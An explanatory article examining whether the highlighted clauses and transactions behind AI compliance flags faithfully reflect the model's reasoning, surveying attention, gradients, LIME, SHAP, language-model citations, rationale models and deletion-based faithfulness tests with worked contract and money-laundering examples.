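# Are the highlights behind AI compliance flags faithful explanations or only persuasive ones?

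## What does the highlight behind a compliance flag claim?

A compliance flag is an AI system's warning that a document, transaction or application may break a rule and needs review. Banks use such systems to watch payments for signs of money laundering, and legal teams use them to check contracts against data-protection law or company policy. A contract may run to a hundred pages and an account to thousands of payments, so a flag alone is of little use to a reviewer. Many systems therefore also highlight a clause, a passage or a row in a table of transactions. The highlight is the part of the input that the system shows the reviewer as the basis of the flag.

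*Deterministic Fuzzy Triage for Legal Compliance Classification and Evidence Retrieval* (Atri, 2026) describes one such arrangement for contracts. Software scores how well each clause matches the text of a rule. Clauses with very high or very low scores get an automatic verdict, and a person reviews the rest. Atri adds that in many regulated settings, audit findings must trace back to specific clauses and reviewers must explain their decisions. Whether a highlight meets both needs, as it seems to, depends on what it means, which is less obvious than it looks.

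### Two invented examples

The following two cases are invented. In the first, a company hands its customers' personal data to an outside supplier, and an AI system checks the data processing agreement between them. The system flags the agreement and highlights clause 12, which lets the supplier appoint sub-processors (other firms that do part of the work) at its own discretion and without notice. The relevant rule is Article 28(2) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law. Under the official text on EUR-Lex, a processor (here, the supplier) needs specific or general written authorisation from the controller (here, the company) before it engages another processor. If the authorisation is general, the processor must still tell the controller about any planned addition or replacement, so that the controller can object. Clause 12 gives the company no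 such chance, and anyone who reads it beside Article 28(2) can see the problem.

Now suppose that clause 12 played no part in the flag. The developers trained the system on agreements that lawyers had sorted into good and bad, and one supplier's standard template often appeared among the bad ones. The system learned to recognise that template by its footer and numbering, and it flags any agreement that uses the template. A separate step then searches for a passage that resembles a breach, and finds clause 12. The flag is correct, and clause 12 is a suitable passage to highlight. But if the supplier corrected clause 12 and kept the footer, the system would still flag the agreement, and it might pass another supplier's agreement that contained the original clause.

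In the second example, a bank's monitoring system raises a money-laundering alert and highlights nine cash deposits of between $9,200 and $9,900, each on a different day. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, explains that US banks must report cash transactions that exceed $10,000 in a single day. Banks must add together a day's transactions if they know they come from the same person, so splitting a large sum within one day does not avoid the report. Making deposits just under the threshold on separate days looks like an attempt to avoid it. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, encouraged reporting of such attempts in a 2026 order that set a $1,000 reporting threshold for certain money services businesses, asking them to report transactions made to evade it. But the system may have raised the alert because of the customer's postcode, where earlier cases had clustered. In that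 case, a shopkeeper on the same street who deposits ordinary takings could also set off an alert.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, construct a similar case from a film review. The reviewer finds a film on the history of Iran interesting and is disappointed only that it is so short. A system wrongly classes the review as negative because of the word "Iran", and would change its answer if the film were about Hawaii. But its developers trained the highlighting part to imitate the reasons people give, and people tend not to give a country's name as a reason for disliking a film. The system therefore highlights "disappointed", and the reader sees an innocent mistake about that word, with no hint of the prejudice behind it.

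### Support, reliance and conviction

A highlight on clause 12 may mean that the clause itself justifies the flag, that the system relied on the clause when it raised the flag, or only that a reviewer will find the clause convincing.

These three claims need different evidence. A lawyer can judge whether the clause supports the flag by comparing it with the regulation, without access to the system. Finding out whether reviewers are convinced by the highlight requires watching or asking them. Careful reading cannot establish whether the system relied on the clause. That takes an experiment, such as rewriting the clause and running the check again. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper on software that processes text, argues that people cannot judge whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning, because if they understood the model they would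 not need the explanation.

Support and reliance can each hold without the other, as four versions of the contract example show.

| | The system relied on the passage | The system relied on something else |
|---|---|---|
| The passage supports the flag | The system highlights clause 12. It flagged the agreement because of the clause's wording, and drops the flag once a lawyer adds a duty to give notice and a right to object. | The system highlights clause 12. It flagged the agreement because it recognised the supplier's template, and keeps the flag after a lawyer corrects the clause. |
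| The passage does not support the flag | The system highlights the template's footer. It did rely on the footer, which breaches nothing. | The system highlights clause 9, on invoicing. The clause breaches nothing, and the flag came from the template. |

A reviewer who sees the footer highlighted might well think it a blunder and dismiss the flag. That would be a mistake here, because the unlawful clause 12 is still in the agreement, unmarked. For the developer, though, the footer highlight is the most valuable thing the system could have shown, because it exposes the shortcut. A highlight on clause 12 looks apt but hides the shortcut. That does no harm in this agreement, where the breach is real, but the system may still flag lawful agreements that use the template and miss unlawful ones that don't.

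### Faithful, plausible, persuasive

Jacovi and Goldberg recommend calling an explanation faithful when it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible when it convinces people. A highlight on clause 12 is faithful if the system relied on that clause, and plausible if it looks right to a reviewer, whether or not the system relied on it. Plausibility is nearly the same as support for a careful lawyer, but a hurried reviewer may accept a highlight on a clause headed "Sub-processors" even though the clause grants every right Article 28(2) requires.

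The meaning of "persuasive" varies more. In *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, Herman (2017) contrasts descriptive explanations, which follow the model as closely as their format allows, with persuasive ones, which give up some of that closeness to suit the user. Even simplifying an explanation makes it persuasive in this sense. In Herman's example, a researcher prunes a decision tree from forty levels to ten so that people can understand it. A system that scores every clause but shows only the top one simplifies in the same way, so many highlights are slightly persuasive in this sense, which is no cause for alarm. Jacovi and Goldberg instead use "persuasiveness" as another name for plausibility.

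For compliance work, a narrower definition of "persuasive" is more useful. An explanation is persuasive if it makes reviewers accept the flag more often, whether or not the flag is right. One can measure this by comparing reviewers who see the highlight with reviewers who do not. A plausible highlight need not be persuasive, because a reviewer may find it sensible and still close the alert.

Herman worried that research would drift towards explanations that please users. Users trust models that match their expectations, so studies that score explanations by user trust will give higher scores to those that match, even where the expectations are wrong. The danger is greatest when someone takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. They argue that a plausible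 but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, see the same danger in finance and law, and think the size and complexity of language models make it worse.

An explanation can also help people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Its users would soon do better because the punctuation marks would alert them to wrong answers, even though the highlights never reflect what the model used. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats utility, or how well an explanation helps users reach their goals, as separate from both faithfulness and plausibility.

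### How much a faithful highlight tells

Faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation simplifies, so on some inputs it will depart from what the model did, and a critic can nearly always find a counterexample. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input. For example, clause 12 might account for a third of the system's score and the template for the rest, or the highlights might be dependable on agreements that lawyers drafted from scratch but not on supplier templates. A compliance department that asks a vendor whether its highlights are faithful should want to know how often they fail and on which types of document.

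Even a very faithful highlight shows only which text influenced the system's decision, not how the system used that text. The same highlight on clause 12 could appear because the system detected that the clause lacks a duty to give notice, or because it reacts to the word "sub-processors" wherever it occurs, in which case it will also flag lawful clauses.

Jacovi and Goldberg raise the possibility that a classifier uses the positions of highlighted words as well as the words themselves. They examined systems in which one part selects words and another classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers commonly accept highlights from such systems as faithful because the classifier sees nothing else. Jacovi and Goldberg trained another model to guess the systems' decisions from the positions of the highlights, without any of the words. On a news-sorting task where chance would give 25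 percent, it guessed correctly 35 to 42 percent of the time, depending on the system, so the positions carried some information about the decisions. This does not prove that the classifiers used that information, as Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge, but nothing in the design prevented it.

Readers tend to make their own assumptions about how a highlight relates to the system's decision. Some treat it as a summary, meaning that the system first picked out what mattered and then decided from that. Others treat it as evidence, meaning that the system decided from the whole document and afterwards picked a passage in support. Jacovi and Goldberg separate these two readings because they support different conclusions. A reviewer who takes the highlight on clause 12 for a summary will assume that nothing else in the agreement counted, including the footer, but that assumption has no basis if the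 highlight is only evidence.

### Flags with no single passage to mark

Some breaches are omissions. Article 28(3) of the GDPR lists terms that a data processing agreement must contain, including duties to delete or return the data when the service ends and to allow audits. If an agreement has no audit clause, there is no offending text to highlight, so the system can either highlight nothing or highlight the most closely related clause, such as one on record-keeping. The second option looks more helpful, but the record-keeping clause does not show that the audit clause is missing, and the reviewer still has to read the whole agreement, including its annexes, to confirm the flag. A plain statement of what the system searched for and did not find would be more useful than a highlight.

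Other breaches arise only from several clauses together. Suppose clause 12 stays as it is, but clause 31 promises thirty days' notice of any new sub-processor, with a right to object, and an annex sets out which clause prevails if they conflict. Clause 12 alone then no longer determines whether there is a breach. The money-laundering alert likewise depends on the run of nine deposits, since a single deposit of $9,400 is unremarkable.

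*COMPACT* (Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) introduces ACE, a benchmark for contract questions of this type, with 4,700 scenarios from 633 contracts. To judge whether the conduct in a scenario complies, a reader must combine clauses, such as a definition with the duty that depends on it, or a general rule with its exception. Some scenarios disguise a clear breach with a reasonable-sounding excuse, and others surround lawful conduct with suspicious details that would make plausible highlights. A language model wrote the scenarios, and a legal expert who checked 50 of them agreed with the label in 46.

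Five small open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, chose correctly among "compliant", "non-compliant" and "not applicable" in 34 to 57 percent of cases, where guessing would give about a third. Training on the ACE benchmark raised this to between 74 and 79 percent. The models were given the relevant clauses, so the scores don't measure the added work of finding those clauses in a long contract. Singh and colleagues trained and tested only small models on ACE, so the scores don't show how well the strongest systems of late 2026 would do. The structure of the problem is the same for those systems, though. When a flag rests on three clauses, a highlight on one of them gives a reviewer too little to check. Sun describes highlights that score pairs of words, or pairs of longer passages, across different parts of the input. Such a display could link clause 12 to clause 31 and let the reviewer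 judge the two together.

### How many flags prove unfounded

Most alerts don't lead to a report to the authorities. Napier AI, a vendor of compliance software, relays figures for one large community bank from GAO's 2020 report on US anti-money-laundering rules. The bank reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018. Sixty led to an investigation, and nine, or about 0.1 percent of the alerts, led to a suspicious activity report, the notice that a US bank sends to the authorities. This bank may not be typical, and reviewers may have closed some valid alerts by mistake.

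The law firm Sidley (2020) notes that FinCEN used a much higher figure, a Bank Policy Institute estimate that banks filed reports on 42 percent of the alerts they had turned into cases. That figure excludes alerts dismissed at first review. The comparable share at GAO's bank is nine out of sixty, or 15 percent.

Vendors' own numbers are consistent with this, though these companies sell compliance software and have reason to stress the burden. One example is the title of a piece by an executive of the vendor Shufti, *Under AMLA, 95% false positives become a regulator’s problem* (Irwin, 2026). *Shield adds AI agents to AmplifAI compliance suite* (Tarre, 2026) reports industry data, cited by the vendor Shield, on the surveillance of staff messages. According to that data, the average financial institution gets about one million first-level alerts a year and fewer than 0.02 percent go beyond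 initial review, which would leave fewer than 200.

Atri's results for contracts imply that roughly 18 percent of the clauses the classifier picked out were correct. It found about 98 percent of the clauses it was looking for, in data where only about 0.6 percent of the examples qualified. Its F1 score, which combines missed clauses and false alarms in one number, was about 0.30. At these rates, it would find 59 of the 60 right clauses in 10,000 examples, along with some 270 wrong ones. A tool that highlights every clause it picks out would highlight those 270 too. If highlights make reviewers more likely to accept flags in general, without helping them tell good flags from bad, most of the extra acceptances will be errors.

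## How are highlights produced?

Software can produce a highlight on clause 12 in several ways. It can use numbers from the model's internal calculations, run the model again on altered copies of the contract, prompt a language model to identify the clause it relied on, or search the contract for a matching passage after the verdict. Some developers instead build the system so that the verdict has to come from the highlighted text, or from a rule that anyone can read. These methods differ in how closely they link the highlight to the flag, and a reviewer who sees only the highlighted passage cannot tell which one the vendor chose.

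Many methods give each word or data point an importance score, a number expressing how much it contributed to the model's output. The software then highlights those with the highest scores.

### Attention weights and gradients

Many systems that process text calculate attention weights as they run. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) studies a simple design in which the model turns each word into a list of numbers and gives each word a weight, with the weights adding up to one. The model then averages the lists according to those weights and computes its output from the average. Colouring the words by weight gives a heatmap, and the words with the highest weights become the highlight.

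Such a highlight may not be faithful, even though the weights are part of the calculation, because the lists of numbers are already mixed by the time the model weighs them. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, point out that in modern networks the numbers at one word's position can carry information from any other word in the text. A heavy weight on "sub-processors" may therefore reflect information from the footer.

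Different weights can also lead to the same output. In a hostile film review, Jain and Wallace's model put most of its attention on the word "waste". They found a second set of weights, centred on the word "was", that left the prediction unchanged, and argued that the two words cannot both be responsible. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what one means by an explanation, and that such substitute weights did badly on their diagnostic test. Their reply leaves open the possibility that attention is informative, but doesn't guarantee that the weights explain a prediction. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants to score input words would use attention when other methods exist for that purpose.

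One method uses gradients, which measure how fast the model's score would change if the numbers representing a word changed slightly. Software computes gradients by working backwards through the network, so it needs access to the model's internals, which the buyer of a closed product usually lacks.

A gradient accurately describes how tiny changes affect the score, but a reviewer wants to know the effect of large ones, such as deleting a clause. Suppose clause 12 has raised the score to 0.99, where it levels off. A tiny change to the clause then barely affects the score, so the gradient is close to zero, even if deleting the clause would lower the score to 0.20.

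Integrated Gradients deals with this by starting from a baseline, such as a blank input, and moving in small steps to the real document, adding up the gradients on the way. The resulting scores sum exactly to the difference between the outputs for the document and the baseline. They also depend on which baseline is used. In their survey of scoring methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) list an all-zero input, the average input and a paraphrase of the sentence among the options. They conclude that every method in this family requires such a choice, and that its scores are meaningful only relative to that choice.

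### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a method that needs no access to the model's internals, only the ability to run it many times. To explain a flag on a contract, LIME makes many copies of the contract, perhaps 5,000, and deletes a random selection of words from each. It runs the model on every copy and records the scores. Then it fits a simple formula that predicts the score by adding up a weight for each word still present. Copies closer to the original count more in the fit. The formula is limited to a few words so that a person can understand it, and the weights of those words are the importance scores.

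One LIME demonstration resembles the supplier's template from the contract example. A classifier sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 percent accuracy on test data. For one message, LIME highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" is part of the message header and appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, 99 percent of which were in the atheism class. The implausible highlight exposed a shortcut that was not apparent from the classifier's accuracy.

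LIME produces a short formula that fits the model's behaviour on the altered copies about as well as a formula of that kind can, which may not be very well. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful explanation of this form if the model behaves in a strongly non-linear way even close to the document. For example, a sum of separate weights cannot represent the rule that clause 12 is unlawful unless clause 31 grants a right to object. The quality of the fit is measurable, though, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that software could show it to the user. A compliance team could reasonably ask a vendor for that number.

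LIME deletes text at random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that LIME's procedure adds uncertainty to its explanations, so two runs on the same contract may produce different highlights. Many of the altered copies are also broken text of a kind that was not in the model's training data, so the model's scores on them may be a poor guide to how it treats real contracts.

### SHAP

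SHAP is the usual choice for transactions and credit applications. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced it, building on a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work among the participants. Each participant's share is called a Shapley value. In SHAP, the participants are the pieces of data about a case, and the proceeds are the rise in the model's score above what it would be without that data.

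An alert might rest on two data points: A, a run of cash deposits just below the reporting threshold, and B, a transfer abroad in the same week. The model's score is 0.10 with neither, 0.30 with A alone, 0.20 with B alone and 0.80 with both. SHAP adds the data points one at a time, credits each with the rise in the score when it is added, and averages these credits over all possible orders, of which there are two here.

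| Order of arrival | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 |
| B, then A | 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The two values sum to 0.70, which is the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.80. For any number of data points, the general formula for data point *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

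where *F* is the set of all the data points and *v(S)* is the score when the model knows only those in *S*. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* arrive before *i*.

Now suppose the reviewer learns that the deposits belonged to another customer and removes A. The score falls from 0.80 to 0.20, a drop of 0.60, although A's Shapley value is only 0.40. Removing B instead lowers the score to 0.30, a drop of 0.50, although B's Shapley value is only 0.30. The two drops add up to 1.10, more than the entire score of 0.80.

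Both calculations are correct. A alone adds 0.20, B alone adds 0.10, and having both adds another 0.40. SHAP divides the rise without counting anything twice, so it splits the joint 0.40 equally between A and B. Removing either data point eliminates the entire joint 0.40, so each removal counts all of it. A Shapley value is therefore a data point's share of the score, whereas removing the data point shows what the score would be without it.

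The difference can change a decision. If the bank raises an alert at any score above 0.35, someone who subtracts A's Shapley value from the total gets 0.40 and concludes that the alert would stand without the deposits. The score without them would actually be 0.20, too low for an alert. The same mistake with B gives 0.50 instead of 0.30.

Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that explain a score as a sum, only Shapley values meet three conditions together. The values add up to the model's output, a missing data point gets zero, and a data point's value never falls if the model changes to rely on it at least as much as before, whatever else is present. The proof covers how the score is divided among data points. It does not show that the alert would disappear without the data point with the top SHAP value, as a reviewer might assume.

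Most models cannot take a blank, so to run one without a given data point, the software has to put something in its place. It can draw values from other customers at random, or only from customers who resemble this one in the remaining data points. Sarpong and Commey note that the two options give the same result only when the data points are statistically independent, which in banking data they rarely are. If a model receives a customer's postcode and income but ignores the postcode, the second option can still give the postcode credit, because knowing it changes the best guess about income. An investigator would then see a highlighted postcode that had no effect on the alert.

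Exact calculation also takes a lot of computation. Two data points have four combinations, but twenty have more than a million, so software usually estimates the values from a sample or uses shortcuts that suit a particular type of model.

SHAP is nonetheless widely used in credit risk and anti-money-laundering work, according to *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026), and *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) describes scoring with SHAP or LIME after the fact as close to a default in credit risk. Some lenders are now experimenting with using a language model to turn the scores into a paragraph for staff. The paragraph may misrepresent the scores, just as the scores may misrepresent the model they explain. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) tests language models in credit lending on two tasks, describing a ranking they are given and working out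 the ranking themselves, and recommends them only for the first.

### Citations from a language model

Newer contract tools often give a language model the whole agreement and ask for a verdict, a reason and a clause number or quotation. The model generates all three piece by piece in the same process, and each piece can depend on the full contract, the instructions and the answer so far. Even if the answer cites clause 12, other text in the contract, such as the footer, may have influenced the verdict.

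The order in which the model writes its verdict and citation matters a little. If the verdict comes first, it cannot depend on a citation the model hasn't written yet, though it may still depend on the clause itself. Asking for the citation first lets it influence the verdict but does not ensure that it will. Many current models also write out long reasoning before the answer, so they may have reached the verdict and citation in a different order from the one the reviewer sees.

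*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) counts a citation as faithful only if the model received the cited document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. In the paper's example, a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document saying so. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may equally have produced the answer from its training and then selected a document that agreed, in which case the citation is post-rationalised. The reader sees the same text either way. According to the paper, citations written along with the answer may be faithful but are not guaranteed to be, and many in its experiment failed the causal test.

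Software can check that a quotation appears in the contract. This catches invented quotations, but it doesn't show whether the model used the passage.

In other systems, the model gives its verdict and a separate search tool then looks for the passage that best matches it. The template-spotting system in the contract example highlighted clause 12 this way. Some of these systems retrieve documents before answering but still run a new search to find the citations. Wallat and colleagues call such citations unfaithful "by design". The search may find the clause that the model used, but it only ensures that the passage resembles the verdict. Such a citation is the clearest case of a post-hoc explanation, meaning one produced after the output by a separate step that did not determine it. LIME and SHAP are also post-hoc, but they run the model and record how it responds.

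### Models that select first and predict second

One way to link highlights more firmly to the decision is to give the part of the system that decides only the highlighted words. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built a two-part model that works this way. A generator selects words from the full text, and an encoder makes the prediction from those words alone. The researchers trained both parts together, without labels showing which words to select, and penalised wrong predictions, long selections and selections broken into scattered words.

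The researchers tested the method on beer reviews whose writers had rated appearance, smell and taste separately. For a five-star appearance rating, a good selection would be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". Of the words that the best version selected for appearance, 96 percent were in sentences that people had marked as being about appearance, compared with 81 percent for an attention model. These percentages measure plausibility. The selections are faithful by design, because the encoder received only those words.

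Training the generator and predictor together is difficult. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) describes a "chicken and egg" problem: the generator needs a competent predictor to identify which words matter, and the predictor needs sensible selections to learn from. Jain, Pinter and colleagues found that jointly trained models tended to select either the complete text, which makes a faithful but useless highlight, or nothing.

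The FRESH system trains two models separately. The first learns the task from full texts and supplies importance scores, which can come from attention, gradients or LIME. A simple rule keeps the highest-scoring part of each text, and the second model learns to classify from those snippets alone. The scores need not be faithful to the first model, because even if they are poor, the snippet is still the only text the second model receives.

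The loss in accuracy varies with the task. On film reviews, the best version of FRESH reached an F1 score of 0.94 using 30 percent of the text, compared with 0.95 for a model that used the full text. On summaries of medical trials, it reached 0.68 using 10 percent of the text, compared with 0.73 for the full-text model. The gap was wider on single sentences from film reviews, at 0.81 compared with 0.90. A loss of that size could mean missed breaches in compliance work, so a buyer would want to see the same comparison on contracts like its own.

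The guarantee covers only the last step. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH does not readily show why it selected a particular snippet or how the classifier used it. The first gap is more serious because the selector has read the full text.

Suppose the selector recognises the supplier's template. It could then pass on clause 12 whenever the template appears, and a harmless clause on definitions otherwise. The final classifier would learn to flag any contract for which it receives a clause on sub-processors, whatever the clause says. Its predictions would be accurate on the training data, and the highlight on clause 12 would be strictly faithful, since the classifier received no other text. But the selector would have made the real decision, based on a footer that nobody sees. Lei and colleagues' training objective allows this, because it rewards short, connected selections from which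 the encoder can predict the right answer, and a selection that works as a signal qualifies. Jacovi and Goldberg found that the positions of highlighted words carry some information about the verdict, so the worry has a basis. FRESH trains its parts separately, which prevents them from developing a shared code during training. However, its importance scores still come from a model that has learned the answers, and the classifier can exploit any pattern in what that model selects.

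Later designs partly fix this problem. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) describes one that adds a third model, which predicts the answer from the text left out. Training penalises the selector whenever this prediction is correct. In the template case, the third model could easily predict the answer from the leftover footer, so training would push the selector to include the footer too. Other versions select whole paragraphs, which suit contracts better than scattered words.

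### Quotes before the verdict

A similar idea works with large language models and needs no special training. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool developed with judges and attorneys of the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. In a study, the tool helped law students review cases. A default judgment is a ruling for one side because the other never responded. Before one is granted in a debt-collection case, court staff must check that the creditor's papers meet a list of legal requirements, such as evidence for the date of the last payment. A case file averages about 55 pages.

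The tool, called the Default Assistant, converts the file to text and stores it page by page. For each part of a requirement, it takes the following steps.

1. A search retrieves the 4 or 10 pages most relevant to the requirement.
2. A language model, GPT-4.1, extracts the quotes and tables needed to judge it.
3. Ordinary software looks for each extract in the original file, allowing for small differences in the wording of quotes. It replaces each match with text copied directly from the file and drops any extract that it cannot find.
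4. The language model receives the surviving quotes and tables, decides whether the requirement is "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", and writes an explanation that cites them.

Whether the citations are faithful by construction depends on what the model receives in step 4 besides the quoted extracts. Worledge and colleagues write that only the extracts the software located go to the model for the final response. This implies that the model does not receive the unquoted text of the pages at that step, though they never state that the system withholds it. They also say that later steps can use information found in earlier ones, so a decision about the time limit for suing may also draw on a date the tool established earlier. This design ties the quotes to the verdict much more closely than a system that shows the model everything and asks for a citation, but it does not prove that the quotes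 on the screen were the only basis for the verdict.

As with FRESH, most of the open questions concern the steps before the decision. The extracting step processes whole pages together with the legal requirement, so it could settle on an answer and quote only the text that supports it, and the deciding step could not detect this. In the contract example, an extractor that copied clause 12 but omitted clause 31 would make a flag almost inevitable. The flag would truly be based on clause 12, but it would be wrong. Similarly, when the tool reports that a requirement is not satisfied because it found no proof, the verdict depends on the search having retrieved the right pages. Worledge and colleagues saw few retrieval failures in the cases they used for development, but a reviewer cannot rule one out by reading the quotations.

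### Rules and scoring models

Highlights are most firmly linked to the reason for a flag when the system is simple enough to serve as its own explanation. For example, if a bank's rule is to raise an alert for five or more cash deposits between $9,000 and $10,000 within two weeks, the software highlights the deposits that met the condition, and the alert depends on nothing else.

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should use machine learning to find models of this kind. One example uses three rules about age, sex and the number of earlier offences to predict whether a person will be arrested within two years. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial product in US courts that uses more than 130 factors. Another example is a scoring system with five lines. Four add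 a point each, such as the line for two or more earlier arrests, and the fifth subtracts a point for people released at 40 or older. A total of −1 means a risk of 11.9 percent, and 4 means 95.3 percent.

A points system like this avoids the problem with A and B. Each item adds the same number of points whatever else is true, so an item's contribution to the total equals the effect of removing it. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) argues more generally that SHAP values are unnecessary for interpretable models, because these models already show which variables they use and how.

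Rudin opposes explaining a complex model afterwards, partly because any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model, and nobody would need the original. One that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong in one case in ten. An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs while using different inputs. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a formula to COMPAS that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. Rudin also complains that highlights do not show how the model used the parts they mark. In one example, the highlighted parts of a dog photograph look much the same for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute".

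Rudin calls it a myth that simple models are less accurate, at least for data in tables with meaningful columns. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed set of data, while being able to understand the results and correct the data brought larger gains. Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how well interpretable models perform.

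Lenders seem unpersuaded. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* states that the best complex models beat interpretable ones such as logistic regression by too large a margin for institutions to give up. This counts against Rudin, who names logistic regression among the simple methods that often do about as well as complex ones once the data is suitably prepared. But if the margin comes from tests on a fixed dataset, the question remains open, because such tests leave out the kind of gain Rudin saw in the electrical-grid project. Rudin's milder proposal would produce the figures needed to decide. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) accepts the case for tabular data but doubts that it extends to images and sound, and adds that organisations with older systems they cannot open can only explain them from outside.

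Others defend explanations that are only approximate. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, observe that human experts often give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgment, and that people rely on those reasons anyway. They also cite an experiment in which explanations helped users predict how a model's output would change with its input. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, compares explanations to simplified scientific models, which are useful despite being literally false, as long as people test them and state their limits. Oh assumes a model that researchers can access and excludes proprietary and generative systems, so this defence doesn't cover a closed contract checker built on a language model.

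Rudin's logical argument is also weaker for a single flag than for a whole model. A summary of everything a model does will be wrong in some cases, but a statement about one flag can be true, for example that the flag goes away when a lawyer rewrites clause 12. Explaining why the model reacts to that clause is harder, and Rudin's criticism of highlights still applies there.

Contracts also pose a practical obstacle, because rules need facts to work on. A rule might be "flag the agreement if the company has no right to object to a new sub-processor", but the contract must first be read to establish whether that right exists, and a language model now usually does this. *SAE-Audit* (2026) tries a compromise on clinical trial protocols. Its system breaks the text into many concepts, predicts from a weighted sum of them, and reports the five largest contributions along with the total of the rest.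 The researchers deleted the passages behind predictions of whether a trial would be completed. Relative to deleting random passages, this had a larger effect on the system than on two language models that had quoted their own evidence. The system had no such advantage when estimating a trial's size. Readers can inspect the sum, but a neural network still determines how strongly each concept is present in the text. A contract rule has the same limitation. The alert follows from the answer "no right to object", but it is still unknown whether that answer came from clause 12 or from the footer.

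## How can one test whether a flag depends on its highlight?

To find out whether a flag came from clause 12 or from the template's footer, a tester can change only one of them and run the system again. The simplest change is deletion. If the system relied on clause 12, its score should fall when the clause is deleted and stay high when it is given the clause alone.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

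DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *ERASER*, turned these two expectations into measures. ERASER is a collection of seven text datasets in which people marked the passages that support each answer. For a document $x$ with a highlighted part $r$, let $m(x)_j$ be the model's score for its original output $j$. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)_j-m(x\setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency}=m(x)_j-m(r)_j$$

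where $x\setminus r$ is the document without the highlighted part. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the score when a tester removes the highlight, and a large fall is good. Sufficiency is the fall when the tester keeps only the highlight. Here a small fall is good, despite the name.

Suppose a schedule at the back of the flagged agreement repeats clause 12 almost word for word, and the system flags anything scoring above 0.50. The scores in this table are invented.

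| Text the system receives | Score | Fall from 0.92 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole agreement | 0.92 | |
| The agreement without clause 12 | 0.85 | 0.07 (comprehensiveness) |
| Clause 12 alone | 0.88 | 0.04 (sufficiency) |
| The agreement without a randomly chosen clause | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| The agreement without clause 12 and the schedule | 0.20 | 0.72 |

Clause 12 looks excellent on sufficiency and poor on comprehensiveness. DeYoung and colleagues take a low comprehensiveness score to suggest that the passage did not influence the output, which would make this highlight unfaithful. But the last row suggests that the system could still find the same terms in the schedule when clause 12 was removed, because the flag's score collapsed only when both were missing. Duplicated evidence can therefore lower the comprehensiveness score even when the system uses the highlighted clause.

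When two passages say the same thing, removing only one may barely lower the score. The separate drops then add up to too little, whereas in the SHAP example they added up to too much.

A system that used only the schedule would show the same drop as the last row, so that row does not prove that clause 12 mattered. Another run with only the schedule deleted helps show whether it did. If the score stays near 0.85, either copy is enough, and clause 12 is a fair but incomplete highlight. If it falls to about 0.20, the flag depended on the schedule, and the highlight is on the wrong copy.

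Contracts often repeat themselves in definitions, schedules and order forms, so a tester should look for duplicates before deleting anything. Software can also account for duplicates. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) uses a method that hides the words with the highest importance scores, then recalculates the scores on the remaining text before hiding more. A second copy of the evidence should then move up the ranking.

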